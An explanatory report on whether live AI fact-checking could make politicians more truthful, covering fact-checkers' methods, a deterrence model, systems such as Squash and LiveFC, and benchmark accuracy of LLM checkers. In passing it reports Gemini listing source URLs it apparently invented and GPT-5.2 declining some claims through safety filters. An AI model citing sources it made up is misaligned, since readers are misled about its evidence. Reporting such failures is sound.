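# Would real-time AI fact-checking make political speech more truthful?

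## How a fact-check could change what politicians say

Fact-checkers test a specific factual claim and publish the evidence for and against it, usually with a verdict such as "true", "half true" or "false". Specialised journalists have done this for political speech since the early 2000s, but the work is slow. Software built on large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI that reads and writes text, can now deliver a verdict at little cost while a politician is still talking. A broadcaster or social media platform could therefore check every factual claim in a debate instead of a handful. The question is whether this would deter politicians, which here means that they make fewer false claims because a checker has caught them or because they expect one to.

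### How checkers work

A fact-check needs a claim that evidence could show to be true or false, which excludes opinions, promises and vague remarks. Staff at PolitiFact, a US site with more than 18,000 checks in its archive by 2022, search speeches, advertisements, interviews and posts for such claims. They cannot check them all. According to *Principles of PolitiFact* (Adair, 2013), they choose by asking whether a claim rests on a verifiable fact, leaves a misleading impression, is significant, is likely to be repeated, and would make a typical person wonder if it is true, and they ignore obvious slips of the tongue.

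FactCheck.org, a project of the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, spends equal time on statements by Republicans and Democrats. According to FactCheck.org's *Our Process* (2025), its staff drop a claim once the speaker's evidence supports it. They therefore publish mostly about false or misleading claims, so readers can't use their articles to work out how often politicians are wrong.

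PolitiFact and FactCheck.org both place the burden of proof on the speaker. In *PolitiFact's checklist for thorough fact-checking*, Holan (2022) advises reporters to start by asking the person who made the claim for evidence, then to consult earlier fact-checks, web searches, specialised databases and experts who might disagree with one another. FactCheck.org's staff also go to primary sources, such as the Bureau of Labor Statistics for employment figures and congressional records for votes.

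PolitiFact's verdicts fall on a six-point scale:

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| True | Accurate, with nothing significant missing |
| Mostly true | Accurate, but in need of clarification or more information |
| Half true | Partly accurate, but missing important details or out of context |
| Mostly false | Some truth in it, but silent on critical facts that would change the impression |
| False | Not accurate |
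| Pants on Fire | Not accurate, and ridiculous as well |

At PolitiFact, the writer recommends a rating and three editors meet to decide it. Lucas Graves, a researcher, sat in on 25 of these meetings and found that two of the three editors had to agree, according to Ballotpedia's *The methodologies of fact-checking*. He also found that most meetings took 10 to 15 minutes, though a few took hours. PolitiFact still used the three-editor vote in 2026, when its chief correspondent, Louis Jacobson, described it to iMEdD, a Greek journalism organisation. He added that the newsroom now uses AI for transcription and in an internal system for rating claims.

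FactCheck.org doesn't use a rating scale. Its co-founder Brooks Jackson argued that graded ratings are subjective, because there is no agreed way to measure how false a partly false statement is. His example was a senator who said that a majority of Americans are conservative. In the poll behind the claim, 40% called themselves conservative, 35% moderate and 21% liberal. PolitiFact rated the claim "mostly true" and later "half true". Jackson would have called it false and noted that conservatives were still the largest of the three groups. He conceded that ratings are popular and attract attention, which matters if the aim is to influence politicians as well as inform careful readers.

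### From FactCheck.org to AI checking

Jackson and Kathleen Hall Jamieson, a scholar of political communication, founded FactCheck.org in 2003. PolitiFact followed in 2007, as did the Washington Post's Fact Checker column, which gave false claims up to four "Pinocchios". The Duke Reporters' Lab counted about 180 active projects worldwide at the end of 2016 and 464 at the peak in 2024. By June 2026, after Meta had ended its US fact-checking programme and the Post had dropped its column, the number had slipped to 437, according to Ryan's *2026 census* (2026). Over the same years, fact-checkers automated parts of their work. The Spanish site Newtral built Claim Hunter, which transcribed audio, picked out statements to check and monitored the Twitter accounts of 400 politicians, according to PolitiFact. At the British charity Full Fact, software supplies a live transcript and flags claims that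 staff may have checked before, but people still write the verdicts, as *Multitasking, AI tools and 22,785 words of preparation* (Full Fact, 2025) explains. LLMs made it possible to automate the verdicts too. DeVerna and Yan (2025) tested 15 LLMs on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had rated, in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*. Because human checks take hours or days, Arya, Yenne and Kumar (2026) combined an LLM with web search to judge claims less than a day old, in *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims*. In the autumn of 2026 a company called Verum Signal rated 1,212 claims from 25 debates in US state and congressional races, most of them live, according to its report *The 2026 debates, claim by claim* (2026). In *Live press conferences, claim by claim*, the company says it gets from claim to evidence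 "usually in under a minute", which suggests that the process is mostly automated.

### Two routes to more truthful speech

A fact-check could change political speech through voters. Listeners learn that a claim is false and stop rewarding politicians for making it, so politicians drop it. A fact-check could also work through reputation. A politician may want to avoid a public rating of "false" because it is embarrassing and might damage their career, even if it changes no voter's mind.

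In *The Effect of Fact-checking on Elites*, Nyhan and Reifler (2014) separated the effect of fact-checking on voters from its effect on politicians. They judged the evidence on voters to be mixed, because people often avoid unwelcome information and those most inclined to believe a falsehood may resist its correction. But they argued that checking might still work on politicians directly. Elected officials tend to avoid risk, and a bad rating can produce bad coverage, which can hurt their chances of re-election, party leadership or higher office. Opponents can also use the rating against them. Campaign professionals disagreed about how much this mattered. In 2012 a presidential candidate's pollster said, "We're not going to let our campaign be dictated by fact checkers." Two years later the Republican consultant Rick Wilson said there was "less and less latitude for B.S." in political advertisements.

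Two decades of fact-checking have not stopped politicians from saying false things. PolitiFact has checked Donald Trump about 1,300 times and put roughly three-quarters of those claims in its bottom three ratings. Trump "doesn't seem to be fazed", Jacobson told iMEdD, and keeps repeating claims that checkers have debunked. This is good evidence that frequent checking does not stop every speaker, but weak evidence about deterrence in general. Nyhan and Reifler explained that the right comparison is with what politicians would have said without fact-checkers, which nobody observes directly. They also expected presidents and presidential candidates to be the hardest to deter. A state legislator gets little coverage, so one bad rating makes up a larger share of it, and has less money for advertising to counter the rating.

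A checking system would need a different design for each route. To work through voters, verdicts have to reach and persuade a large public. To work through reputation, they may need only a few readers, provided these include the journalists, donors, party leaders and rivals whom the politician worries about. The reputational route also depends on what the politician expects. In an experiment, Nyhan and Reifler mailed letters to randomly chosen state legislators, warning them of the damage that a bad rating could do. The letters didn't change the fact-checkers' work, so they could affect the legislators only by changing their sense of the risk. The routes are partly connected, though. If politicians learned that voters never react to a "false" rating, they would probably find one much less embarrassing.

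### When a false claim pays

A simple rule covers both routes. It resembles the way economists model crime and punishment, and it is a simplification, not an established finding about politicians. A speaker makes a false claim when

**g > p × v × c**

The gain, *g*, is how much more the speaker gets from the false claim than from the best accurate claim they could have made instead. It may be votes, money, applause or a headline. It is often small. The senator in Jackson's example would have lost very little by saying that more Americans call themselves conservative than moderate or liberal. The gain is large when the truth is useless to the speaker.

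On the other side, *p* is the chance that somebody checks the claim, *v* is the share of the relevant audience that both sees the check and accepts it, and *c* is what the speaker would lose if that whole audience saw and accepted it. Viewers who see a "false" on the screen but dismiss it as partisan don't count toward *v*, and neither do those who would have believed it but missed it. The relevant audience is the electorate if the check works through voters, and a much smaller group if it works through reputation. Checkers can try to increase *c*. For example, the Post's column reserved the right to give more Pinocchios to a claim it had already debunked, so that repeating the claim would hurt the speaker more than making it once.

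The three terms multiply, so if any one is very low, the deterrent is weak even if the others are high. Checking every claim deters no politicians if no one believes the checks, or if everyone believes them but votes as before.

AI directly increases *p*. Full Fact needs between four and ten people to cover a live event, and it published more than 20 posts during the busiest debate of the 2024 British election campaign. Verum Signal averaged about 48 rated claims per debate over its season. The two figures don't count quite the same thing, but AI clearly allows more checking. The increase should be greatest below the national level. The Duke Reporters' Lab's *Vast gaps in fact-checking across the U.S. allow politicians to elude scrutiny* found that most politicians at those levels are not checked at all. Nyhan and Reifler also expected a single bad rating to matter most for these politicians.

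It is unclear how *v* and *c* would change. A verdict that appears during the debate reaches people who have just heard the claim, which could raise *v*. But *v* could fall if viewers stop reading when there are forty-eight verdicts in an evening, or if they trust software less than a newsroom. *c* could rise because opponents would get a searchable record of every false statement. It could also fall because every candidate would have such a record, making a "false" verdict less embarrassing. If *p* doubles, *v* halves and *c* stays the same, the speaker has no more reason to be truthful than before.

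The rule assumes that the verdict is right and that the speaker knows or suspects the claim is false. If a checker also marks true claims as false, honest speakers are penalized too, and lying is deterred only by the difference between the expected penalty for a false claim and the expected penalty for a true one. A checker that marked claims false at random would therefore not deter lying at all. Speakers who sincerely believe a false claim don't weigh the penalty for lying, so a check can help them only by informing them. Full Fact has a staff member whose job during live events includes contacting politicians or their offices to ask for corrections.

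### Three meanings of "more truthful"

When *p × v × c* rises above *g*, the false claim is no longer worth making. The rule does not determine what the speaker says instead, so the meaning of "more truthful" matters. It can mean fewer false claims, a lower share of false claims among the checkable ones, or better-informed listeners. An invented example shows how much these outcomes can differ. Suppose a candidate's standard speech contains 20 checkable claims, six of them false, and a checking system is then introduced.

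| What happens | Checkable claims | False claims | Share false | What listeners know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before checking | 20 | 6 | 30% | Starting point |
| The candidate turns vague | 8 | 4 | 50% | Less: they hear 4 true claims, not 14 |
| The candidate adds safe, familiar facts | 40 | 8 | 20% | About the same |
| The speech stays as it was, and viewers accept the verdicts | 20 | 6 | 30% | More: they can tell which 6 claims are false |

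An evaluator who counted false claims would call the vague speech a success and the padded one a failure, while one who measured the share of claims that were false would conclude the opposite. Neither would find any improvement in the last row, where the audience gained the most.

Counts and shares of false claims also depend on how the evaluator classifies statements, including whether "half true" is grouped with the false claims. PolitiFact gives a single overall rating to a statement that contains several assertions. A speech can also mislead without containing a false sentence. Jacobson described Barack Obama as very careful with facts, but said that he might stress some points and leave out less flattering ones. Detecting that would require measuring what listeners believe afterwards.

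### The steps that must all succeed

The first four steps below must work for a fact-check to leave listeners better informed, and all six must work for it to change what politicians say. If each step worked four times in five, independently of the others, all six would work about one time in four.

1. The checker picks out the claim and recognises it as checkable.
2. The checker judges it correctly.
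3. The people who matter to the outcome see the verdict.
4. They believe it.
5. The speaker loses something by it, or expects to.
6. The speaker responds by being accurate, and not by turning vague or attacking the checker.

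## Checking a spoken claim within seconds

Software that checks speech live usually works in seven steps. Suppose two candidates for state governor debate in October 2026. The incumbent took office in January 2023, and her challenger says, "She's had four years, and unemployment doubled." The table shows what happens to this invented sentence at each step. The times are plausible guesses for current software, not measurements.

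| Step | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Transcribe the speech and identify the speaker | Challenger: "She's had four years, and unemployment doubled." | 1–2 seconds |
| 2. Find the checkable claims | "Unemployment doubled" ("She's had four years" is checkable too, but trivial) | 1 second |
| 3. Rewrite the claim so that it stands alone | "The state's unemployment rate is twice what it was when the governor took office in January 2023." | 1–2 seconds |
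| 4. Look for an existing fact-check | A check of a similar claim from the spring, with older figures | 1 second |
| 5. Retrieve fresh evidence | Official monthly figures: 3.0% in January 2023, 4.5% in the latest month | 5–15 seconds |
| 6. Reach a verdict or abstain | False: the rate rose by half | 3–10 seconds |
| 7. Display the verdict | A caption with the challenger's name, the claim and the figures | 1 second, or 30–60 if an editor approves it first |

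The whole process takes 13 to 32 seconds without an editor and 42 to 91 seconds with one. Each step uses the previous step's output, so an early mistake can spoil everything after it.

Much of the public evidence about these mistakes comes from two systems. Bill Adair, PolitiFact's founder, led a team at Duke University's Reporters' Lab that spent four years on the first, Squash. He listed its faults in *The lessons of Squash, our groundbreaking automated fact-checking platform* (2021). *LiveFC* (Venktesh and Setty, 2024) describes a newer system for live audio streams.

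### From sound to a checkable claim

*Voxtral Realtime* (2026) presents a speech-recognition model that transcribes 13 languages less than a second behind the speaker, about as accurately as software that processes finished recordings. A longer delay makes it more accurate. O'Boyle and Feng, two students on the Duke project, noted in *Developing Automated Tools for Political Fact-Checking* that political events are harder to transcribe than most recordings because audiences applaud and politicians talk over each other.

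Some transcription errors are easy to spot. When the former Iowa governor Tom Vilsack spoke at the 2020 Democratic convention of "the powerful storm that swept through Iowa", Squash's transcript began "Armpit sweat through". An error that leaves a sensible sentence is more dangerous because nothing in the transcript will look wrong. If the software writes "employment doubled", the later steps will check a claim that the challenger never made.

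The software must also work out who is speaking. Every half second, LiveFC analyses the last five seconds of sound and compares each voice with those it has already stored. A voice that differs enough from all of them counts as a new speaker. If the threshold is too low, the software can count a candidate who raises her voice as another person, while a threshold that is too high can merge two similar voices and attribute an opponent's criticism of the governor to the governor herself. Live systems also miss tone because, as *Context-Aware Multimodal Claim Verification in Spoken Dialogues* (2026) points out, they judge claims from the transcript alone. They would treat a sarcastic "Oh sure, unemployment doubled" as a sincere claim.

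An operator can find checkable claims with a small model trained for that purpose or with a general LLM. Squash used ClaimBuster, an algorithm from the University of Texas at Arlington that scores each sentence. *Data & Technology for Fact-Checking* (Ahlawat, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) reports that of 395 sentences in a State of the Union address, Squash transcribed 370 well and kept 199 as candidate claims. Venktesh and Setty found that their small model beat GPT-4 at finding checkable claims, but they tested it on only 100 sentences, and GPT-4 is several generations old.

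The operator also has to decide how strictly the software filters claims. A filter that is too strict misses false claims without the viewer knowing, while one that is too loose buries important claims under trivial ones. The GDELT Project, which monitors news media, asked Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to list every claim in the transcript of Donald Trump's 2026 State of the Union address. The list included the statement that Los Angeles will host the 2028 Olympics, according to the project's *Legislative Experiments With Gemini* (2026).

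### What "unemployment doubled" means

The challenger left out a date, a place and a definition. Listeners can guess that he means the state and the governor's time in office. But he may be comparing January 2023 with the worst month since then, counting unemployed people instead of using the unemployment rate, or thinking of the city hosting the debate. With the invented figures below, his claim is true on two of these four readings and false on the other two.

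| Reading | January 2023 | Later figure | Doubled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State unemployment rate, to the latest month | 3.0% | 4.5% | No |
| State unemployment rate, to its peak in 2025 | 3.0% | 6.1% | Yes |
| Number of unemployed people in the state, to the latest month | 90,000 | 140,000 | No |
| Unemployment rate in the largest city, to the latest month | 2.6% | 5.3% | Yes |

LiveFC uses an LLM for the rewriting, with instructions to replace pronouns, dates and other references with what they stand for and to keep the speaker's own words as far as possible. The missing details are often earlier in the debate. Squash often failed to identify what "it" or "that" referred to when a politician had named the subject earlier, and it sometimes split a sentence into two parts that seemed unrelated. A model given only "and unemployment doubled" has to guess the rest, and the guess then looks like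 part of the claim.

Gemini seems to have made such a guess in the GDELT Project's experiment. Trump said that a government shutdown had cost "two points on GDP". Gemini rewrote this as 2% of GDP and marked the claim unsupported because it found no evidence of a loss of more than $500 billion. Trump may have meant two percentage points off one quarter's growth rate, which would be a far smaller sum.

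Human checkers have to make the same choices. In his 2018 State of the Union address, Trump said that the country had created 2.4 million jobs "since the election". Poynter (2018), a journalism institute, reported that FactCheck.org's director, Eugene Kiely, replied within seconds that employment had risen by 1.84 million in Trump's first 11 months. Kiely started counting about two months later than Trump. The best protection is for the system to print its interpretation of the claim next to the verdict, for example "state rate, January 2023 to September 2026". If reasonable interpretations give different answers, the system can show both figures or abstain.

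### Finding evidence and reaching a verdict

Matching a claim to an existing fact-check is quick, and journalists have already done the research. Squash relied entirely on this method, using a database of more than 19,000 fact-checks, which their publishers had tagged with the claim and the speaker. It matched 30 of the 199 candidate claims in the State of the Union address. Ahlawat and colleagues put its matching accuracy at 65–80% and concluded that people had to review the results.

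Squash's bad matches often came from a shared word. It paired a sentence by Trump about men walking on the moon with a Washington Post article about the permit process for roads because both contained the word "years". Few viewers would take that match seriously, but an outdated one is harder to notice. When Trump said in 2019 that nearly 5 million Americans had come off food stamps, Squash matched the claim to a fact-check of an earlier figure, 3.9 million, from August 2018.

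Squash often found nothing. It produced two matches in more than an hour of a Joe Biden press conference. The team couldn't use it for state and local events because fact-checkers had published too little about the candidates. Adair's colleagues estimated that it needed dozens of checks on each candidate. LiveFC can search 280,000 fact-checks, but even an archive of that size is little help with a state legislator whom nobody has checked before. A system that covers such politicians has to do its own research.

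LiveFC uses an LLM to break a claim into questions, such as "What was the state's unemployment rate in January 2023?" It sends them to several search engines, including one for academic papers, and ranks the results. A search during a debate will find less evidence than a search the next day. The GDELT Project ran its experiment more than a day after the speech, by which time Gemini could cite fact-checks from major news organisations, and it warned that some verdicts might have differed in real time.

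The GDELT Project published the results without human verification, and some of the evidence in them is poor. Gemini marked as supported a claim that 25,000 soldiers were dying each month in Ukraine, partly because news outlets had reported Trump's figure without refuting it. Several of the source URLs it listed contain strings such as "12345678", which suggests it invented them. An editor could catch both problems by opening the sources, but that takes time.

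In LiveFC, a model decides whether each piece of evidence supports or refutes the claim, and the majority determines the verdict. This is simple and fast, but ten articles that repeat a wrong number can outweigh one official table. The model also has no option to abstain. Gemini used one label, "unsupported", both for claims that the evidence contradicted and for claims it found no evidence about. Trump's claim that an Olympic goalkeeper had faced 46 shots (the official count was 42) got this label. So did his claim about 70,000 new construction jobs, although Gemini had found nothing that settled it either way. Many viewers would read "unsupported" as "false", so a live system needs a separate label for claims it could not settle.

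### Putting the verdict on screen

Adair expected the display to be the simplest part of Squash, but it became one of the hardest. Squash showed each fact-check for 15 seconds so that people could read it. In that time the candidates might make two more claims, and viewers couldn't tell which claim the "false" referred to, or even which candidate. Each verdict was also about an earlier, similar statement, so the team labelled it "Related fact-check", but then worried that viewers wouldn't understand the label.

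A system that checks the new claim itself can avoid the last problem by quoting the claim and naming the speaker. A broadcaster can also delay the video. In a Squash test described in The Atlantic's *How advances in real-time fact-checking might improve our politics* (2019), the speech was shown about 30 seconds late, which gave the software time to add its captions. In the invented example, a 30-second delay would cover almost all the automated process but not an editor's review. Other operators send verdicts to a phone or a live blog, which have room for evidence but make people look away from the debate.

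### Duke's trials

The Reporters' Lab began its live checking with human fact-checkers. Its phone app, FactStream, carried short checks by staff at PolitiFact, FactCheck.org and the Washington Post. The lab first tested the app in January 2018, then again during the State of the Union address on 5 February 2019. Adair reported in *During State of the Union, a failure…and a glimpse of Squash* (2019) that the app worked for ten minutes and delivered two checks from the Post's Glenn Kessler, then crashed and stayed down for the rest of the speech. A surge of traffic had apparently overwhelmed the servers, according to his update to *Live fact-checking of the State of the Union address* (2019).

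Squash was also tested that night, on a password-protected website. It displayed 20 fact-checks, and Adair judged six of them to be "in the ballpark". He was delighted, having hoped only that something would appear, but a broadcaster could hardly have aired the other 14. The team then built Gardener, a tool that let an editor choose the best match or reject them all, and tried it with Squash at the 2020 party conventions, according to Poynter. Editors had to work quickly, which made it hard for Gardener's designers to decide how much to show them. O'Boyle and Feng described an interface that showed only the headline of each fact-check and let a journalist select a match in three key presses. They admitted that a headline might not be enough to judge by. Correcting a faulty transcript took longer, because the software had to process the sentence again.

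Duke also tested on-screen checks with a North Carolina television station in 2020. When Adair ended the Squash project in 2021, he wrote that it wasn't "quite ready for prime time". Three years later he said that automated on-screen checking had largely failed and that he saw little interest from the networks, according to Bauder in *Fact checks were prevalent during and after the Biden-Trump debate*.

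### Two approaches in 2024

Full Fact took a different approach to the debate between Rishi Sunak and Keir Starmer on 4 June 2024, doing most of the research beforehand. Its staff had found that politicians make new claims less often than people think, so they kept a shared document of earlier claims with verdicts and sources. More than a dozen fact-checkers and volunteers added to it during the campaign, and by polling day, a month after the debate, it had grown to 22,785 words. The staff used it for nine televised events.

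During a debate, one person lists the claims, several fact-checkers research them, and at least two editors choose what to publish and review the wording. This is also a matching system, since software flags repeated claims, but people write the database for the debate and approve every match. Fact-checkers can also check some new claims. When Liz Truss said in 2022 that she was the first prime minister to have attended a comprehensive school, a fact-checker contacted her predecessors' old schools and found that Theresa May had attended one too.

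LiveFC automated the whole procedure. Venktesh and Setty ran it on the first debate between Trump and Biden in 2024, where it rated 691 claims, including all 30 that PolitiFact had checked. It also picked out claims that were too minor to matter or that it should not have selected. The researchers removed these afterwards, but a live audience would have seen them. Danish fact-checkers at Tjekdet also tried the system during the European Parliament election that June. Venktesh and Setty wrote that it caught important claims the staff would otherwise have missed. They didn't say how many, and Setty is affiliated with Factiverse, the company behind the system.

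### Live checking in 2026

In 2026, people still seem to make most of the judgements in newsrooms that fact-check live. PolitiFact staff used their archive of earlier checks to check Trump's State of the Union address in February (PolitiFact, 2026). The broadcaster PBS carried their work in a chat on its website (PBS, *Live fact-checking Trump's 2026 State of the Union address*, 2026). In August, PolitiFact announced that it would work with the television station WCVB to check a Massachusetts Senate primary debate in real time (*Live fact-check*, 2026).

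AI is more often used to find claims for people to judge. More than 40 organisations in 30 countries use Full Fact's tools, which process about a third of a million sentences on a typical weekday. Full Fact offered the tools to US newsrooms before the midterms, according to the International Fact-Checking Network. Full Fact's *From AI videos to dodgy bar charts* (2026) reports that the organisation also used them to monitor the media before the UK elections in May, and that its staff wrote just over 15 fact-checks in five weeks. Factiverse's founder said its system had found a thousand checkable statements related to the 2025 Czech election, according to the National Press Club's *Norwegian Startup Helps Media Outlets Identify Disinformation* (2026).

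The best evidence that such tools make live checking possible comes from the Arab world, where Full Fact surveyed 15 organisations that had used its software in 2024. According to Full Fact's *Strengthening Arab fact checking* (2026), twelve said they could now check speeches in real time and publish shortly afterwards, and seven of these had not been able to check live before. These are users' own reports, collected by the supplier, and at least ten other users did not complete the surveys. The organisations lost access in 2025 after Google cut its funding.

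The Brazilian fact-checking organisation Aos Fatos built a tool that compares live audio with the organisation's archive and alerts journalists and interviewers, who can then challenge the speaker on air. Aos Fatos had tested it internally and planned to use it in the 2026 presidential election, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *Fact Match* (2026). In the US midterms, Verum Signal's debate coverage came closest to fully automated checking, but the main source on that coverage is the company's own reports.

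Automation has gone further away from live events. Arya and colleagues designed their system to give verdicts within hours. In *Manual fact-checking is over*, Caulfield (2026) described letting an AI agent check 82 photos from X overnight, unsupervised. After eight years of work on automated fact-checkers, he had spent about a month building the agent and had tuned it on a couple of hundred examples. One post supposedly showed Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez buying a video game in 2004. The agent identified Xbox copies of the game behind them and found that the Xbox edition had not come out until 2005.

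Caulfield called the checks brilliant but wrote that the work "requires human validation", and he gave no error rate. He expects every fact-checker to be supervising a largely automated process by mid-2027. He tested the agent on photos, not speech, and it could work overnight. If it ran for eight hours and handled the photos one at a time, each took about six minutes. That would be very fast for a newsroom but too slow for a caption during a debate.

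### What a live check costs

Operators rarely publish a cost per claim, and Caulfield doesn't give one. Full Fact's figures allow a rough estimate in staff time. If four to ten people work throughout a one-hour debate and publish 20 posts, each post takes 12 to 30 minutes of staff time, not counting preparation.

Checking each claim automatically means paying for transcription, searches and several uses of a model. *When Misinformation Speaks and Converses* (2026) warns that large verification models are expensive to run on continuous streams and recommends arranging verifiers in a cascade. A small model could check the easy claims and pass only the difficult ones to a large model.

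Human review may well cost more than the software. Suppose the software costs 10 cents per claim, and an editor who earns $40 an hour spends two minutes on each verdict. The editor's time then costs $1.33 per claim, or 93% of the total. At Verum Signal's average of about 48 claims per debate, checking a debate would cost about $69, which most broadcasters could afford. But one editor would need about 96 minutes to review all the claims, so a one-hour debate would require at least two editors to keep up.

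## How often AI verdicts on political claims are right

A broadcaster could do without those editors if the software were right often enough. Researchers usually test this by giving an AI system claims that professional fact-checkers have already rated and counting how often the verdicts match. The match rate equals the software's accuracy only if the fact-checkers are right, and they don't always agree with one another.

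### How far human checkers agree

Lee and colleagues (2023), in *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*, compared PolitiFact with Snopes, another US fact-checking site. They matched 749 Snopes checks to PolitiFact checks, and the ratings agreed in 70% of the pairs. They then read the 228 pairs with different ratings and found only one real contradiction. In 98 cases the rating scales differed, since Snopes has extra labels such as "scam" and "satire". In 57 the claims weren't quite the same, and in 59 the sites had focused on different parts of the claim. For example, Snopes rated "false" a claim that members of Congress had voted themselves a 21% pay rise, while PolitiFact rated it "mostly false" because their office budgets had gone up.

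Timing explained the other 13 mismatches. For example, Snopes gave an "unproven" rating to a claim that the rapper DMX had received a Covid vaccine days before his heart attack, and PolitiFact rated it "false" three days later. A live checker will often have to judge a claim before the evidence is available, as Snopes did.

Other comparisons of published checks also found close agreement on clear cases. The American Press Institute's *Fact-checker agreement during U.S. presidential campaigns* reports 95–100% agreement among three leading US checkers on claims in the advertisements of 2008 and 2012. Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, found that PolitiFact and the Washington Post's Fact Checker agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods but less on statements in the ambiguous middle of the scale. Both had checked only one in ten of the statements. Claims that two newsrooms independently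 choose to check are probably clearer than most.

Agreement looks worse when researchers choose the claims. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) found that three hired professionals agreed with one another on 188 posts from X 59.3% of the time, only slightly more often than the chatbot Grok-3 agreed with them (57.9%). Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) tried to limit such disagreement in *NewsBench*, where experts with fact-checking experience judged claims in AI-written news answers. The experts could label a claim only "true" or "false". They were told to reserve "false" for clear contradictions and mark ambiguous claims "true", and a more senior expert settled any remaining disputes.

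The choice of human judge also affects how many false alarms a model appears to raise. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), two people each labelled about 100 claims. By one person's labels, AI judges wrongly rejected three to five of 55 supported claims. The other person was more lenient and accepted 12 claims that GPT-5.2 had rejected.

An AI verdict of "half true" may therefore not be a mistake when PolitiFact said "mostly true", but a verdict of "false" is almost certainly wrong when several professional fact-checkers independently rated the claim "true".

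### What macro F1 measures

Simple accuracy can mislead because fact-checkers mostly publish checks of false claims. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) analyses 214,646 fact-checks from around the world, of which 76.3% rated the claim false, 19.4% mixed or unclear, and 4.3% true. Software that answered "false" every time would be right about 76% of the time on this set, even though it could not tell true claims from false ones.

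Many researchers therefore report a score called macro F1. For each possible verdict, they calculate precision and recall. For "false", precision is the share of claims marked false that were actually false, and recall is the share of false claims that the software marked false. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either number is low. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all the verdicts, so rare verdicts count as much as common ones.

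The software that always answers "false" has a precision of 0.763 and a recall of 1 for that verdict, so its F1 is 0.87. Its F1 for the other two verdicts is 0, so its macro F1, the average of the three, is only 0.29 out of a possible 1. A macro F1 of 0.8 doesn't mean 80% of the verdicts are right, and scores from tests with different numbers of possible verdicts aren't directly comparable.

### Claims that someone has already checked

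In a test published in November 2025, DeVerna and Yan had 15 models choose one of PolitiFact's six ratings or answer "not enough information", so a model got no credit for "mostly false" when PolitiFact had said "false". Standard models working from memory had a macro F1 of about 0.1 to 0.3. Models trained to reason at length before answering did not consistently do better. Those that did gained 0.06 on average, and one Gemini model scored 0.03 lower. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 and that of its smaller version by 0.35, but Google's Gemini models did worse with search and rarely cited any page.

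The models did best when the researchers gave them summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, retrieved from a database of about 24,000. GPT-4o then reached 0.90. But every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the right summary was among the top three results 96% of the time, so the models mostly had to recognise the matching article and copy its rating. That is useful, and Squash couldn't do it well, but it is weak evidence of how well a model would judge a claim that nobody has checked.

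The gains from web search have the same weakness. In 46% of its answers, GPT-4o with search linked to the PolitiFact article that had rated the claim. During a debate, that article exists only if the politician is repeating a claim PolitiFact has already rated.

All 15 models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are out of date. Leaked answers could inflate newer models' scores too, because those models may have read the fact-checks in training. In *LiveFact*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) showed how large this effect can be by deliberately training models on the answers to their own test. One model's accuracy rose from 77% to 99.9%, then fell to 85% when the researchers replaced the names in the claims with invented ones.

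### Claims from the same day

Arya and colleagues avoided this problem by hiring seven professional fact-checkers for six days to judge 174 claims less than 24 hours old. Their system, RealTiCheck, collects articles, classifies each by whether it supports the claim, and labels the claim supported if the share of supporting articles passes a threshold. With the threshold at 25%, its F1 for supported claims was 0.83. At 75%, its precision was 0.88, meaning the professionals agreed with about seven in eight of its "supported" verdicts. On claims where the professionals were unanimous, its F1 was 0.87, which suggests that some of its apparent errors reflected disagreement among the professionals.

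These figures describe the claims that RealTiCheck confirmed. A politician would care more about how many of its negative verdicts were wrong, which the precision for supported claims doesn't measure. The study also found that restricting the evidence to relevant articles from mainstream news improved macro F1 by 19% on older test claims. A tuned threshold often beat the simple majority vote that LiveFC uses.

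Xu and colleagues controlled the evidence more tightly. For 737 news events from November 2025, they gave each model only the evidence available three days before the headline, on the day, or three days after, and asked it to label claims about the event real, fake or ambiguous. Three days before the headline, the evidence was too thin to settle 84% of the claims. With that evidence, GPT-5.2 gave the appropriate label 81% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, did so 24% of the time because it kept giving definite verdicts.

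On the day of the headline, the evidence contradicted 1,390 of the claims. GPT-5.2 marked 83% of these as fake and accepted only three as real. It called another 147 ambiguous and gave no answer on 83, which the researchers attribute to safety filters reacting to sensitive subjects. One claim it called ambiguous was that a senior US diplomat had privately demanded the release of exactly 200 Palestinian prisoners. The researchers counted this as excess caution, though many editors would probably have preferred that answer for a claim about a private conversation. GPT-5.2's overall accuracy that day was 76%, which implies a lower rate, about 73%, on claims that were real or ambiguous. An AI model wrote the claims and people reviewed them, so they may be easier or harder to judge than what politicians say.

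Chatbots do better when the answer is in a news article they can find. Over two weeks in February 2026, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, gave six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions, each with five options, based on same-day BBC reporting in six languages. Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% right, Grok 4 got 95.0% and GPT-5 got 85.0%. In a one-day comparison, when the chatbots had to answer in their own words, accuracy fell by 11–13 points for the best systems and by 16–17 on average. The scores without answer options are the better guide to fact-checking, because a fact-checker has no list of answers to choose from.

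More than 70% of the errors occurred because the chatbot found the wrong page or nothing relevant. When it found the right page, it almost always extracted the right answer. County budgets and state agency spreadsheets are usually harder to find online than BBC articles, so these errors should be most common in the local races where AI could add the most coverage.

Suzgun and colleagues also slipped small false details into some of the questions. Accuracy fell to between 19% and 70%, depending on the chatbot, and the most vulnerable one accepted the invented detail 64% of the time. This matters for fact-checking because the input is often false by design. A system that responds to "Why did unemployment double?" by searching for reasons has already accepted that unemployment doubled. The operator can reduce the risk by having the model look up the figures before showing it the politician's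 version.

### Newer models

Studies from the second half of 2026 cover more recent models. In *OpenFC* (2026), GPT-5.4's accuracy on one set of claims rose from 44% without search to 65% with it. Search raised the share of refuted claims it correctly identified from 47% to 83%, but lowered the share of supported claims it identified from 82% to 74%. Even with search, it identified only 9% of the claims on which the evidence conflicted. Many political claims are of this kind, so an operator can't rely on the model to abstain when it should.

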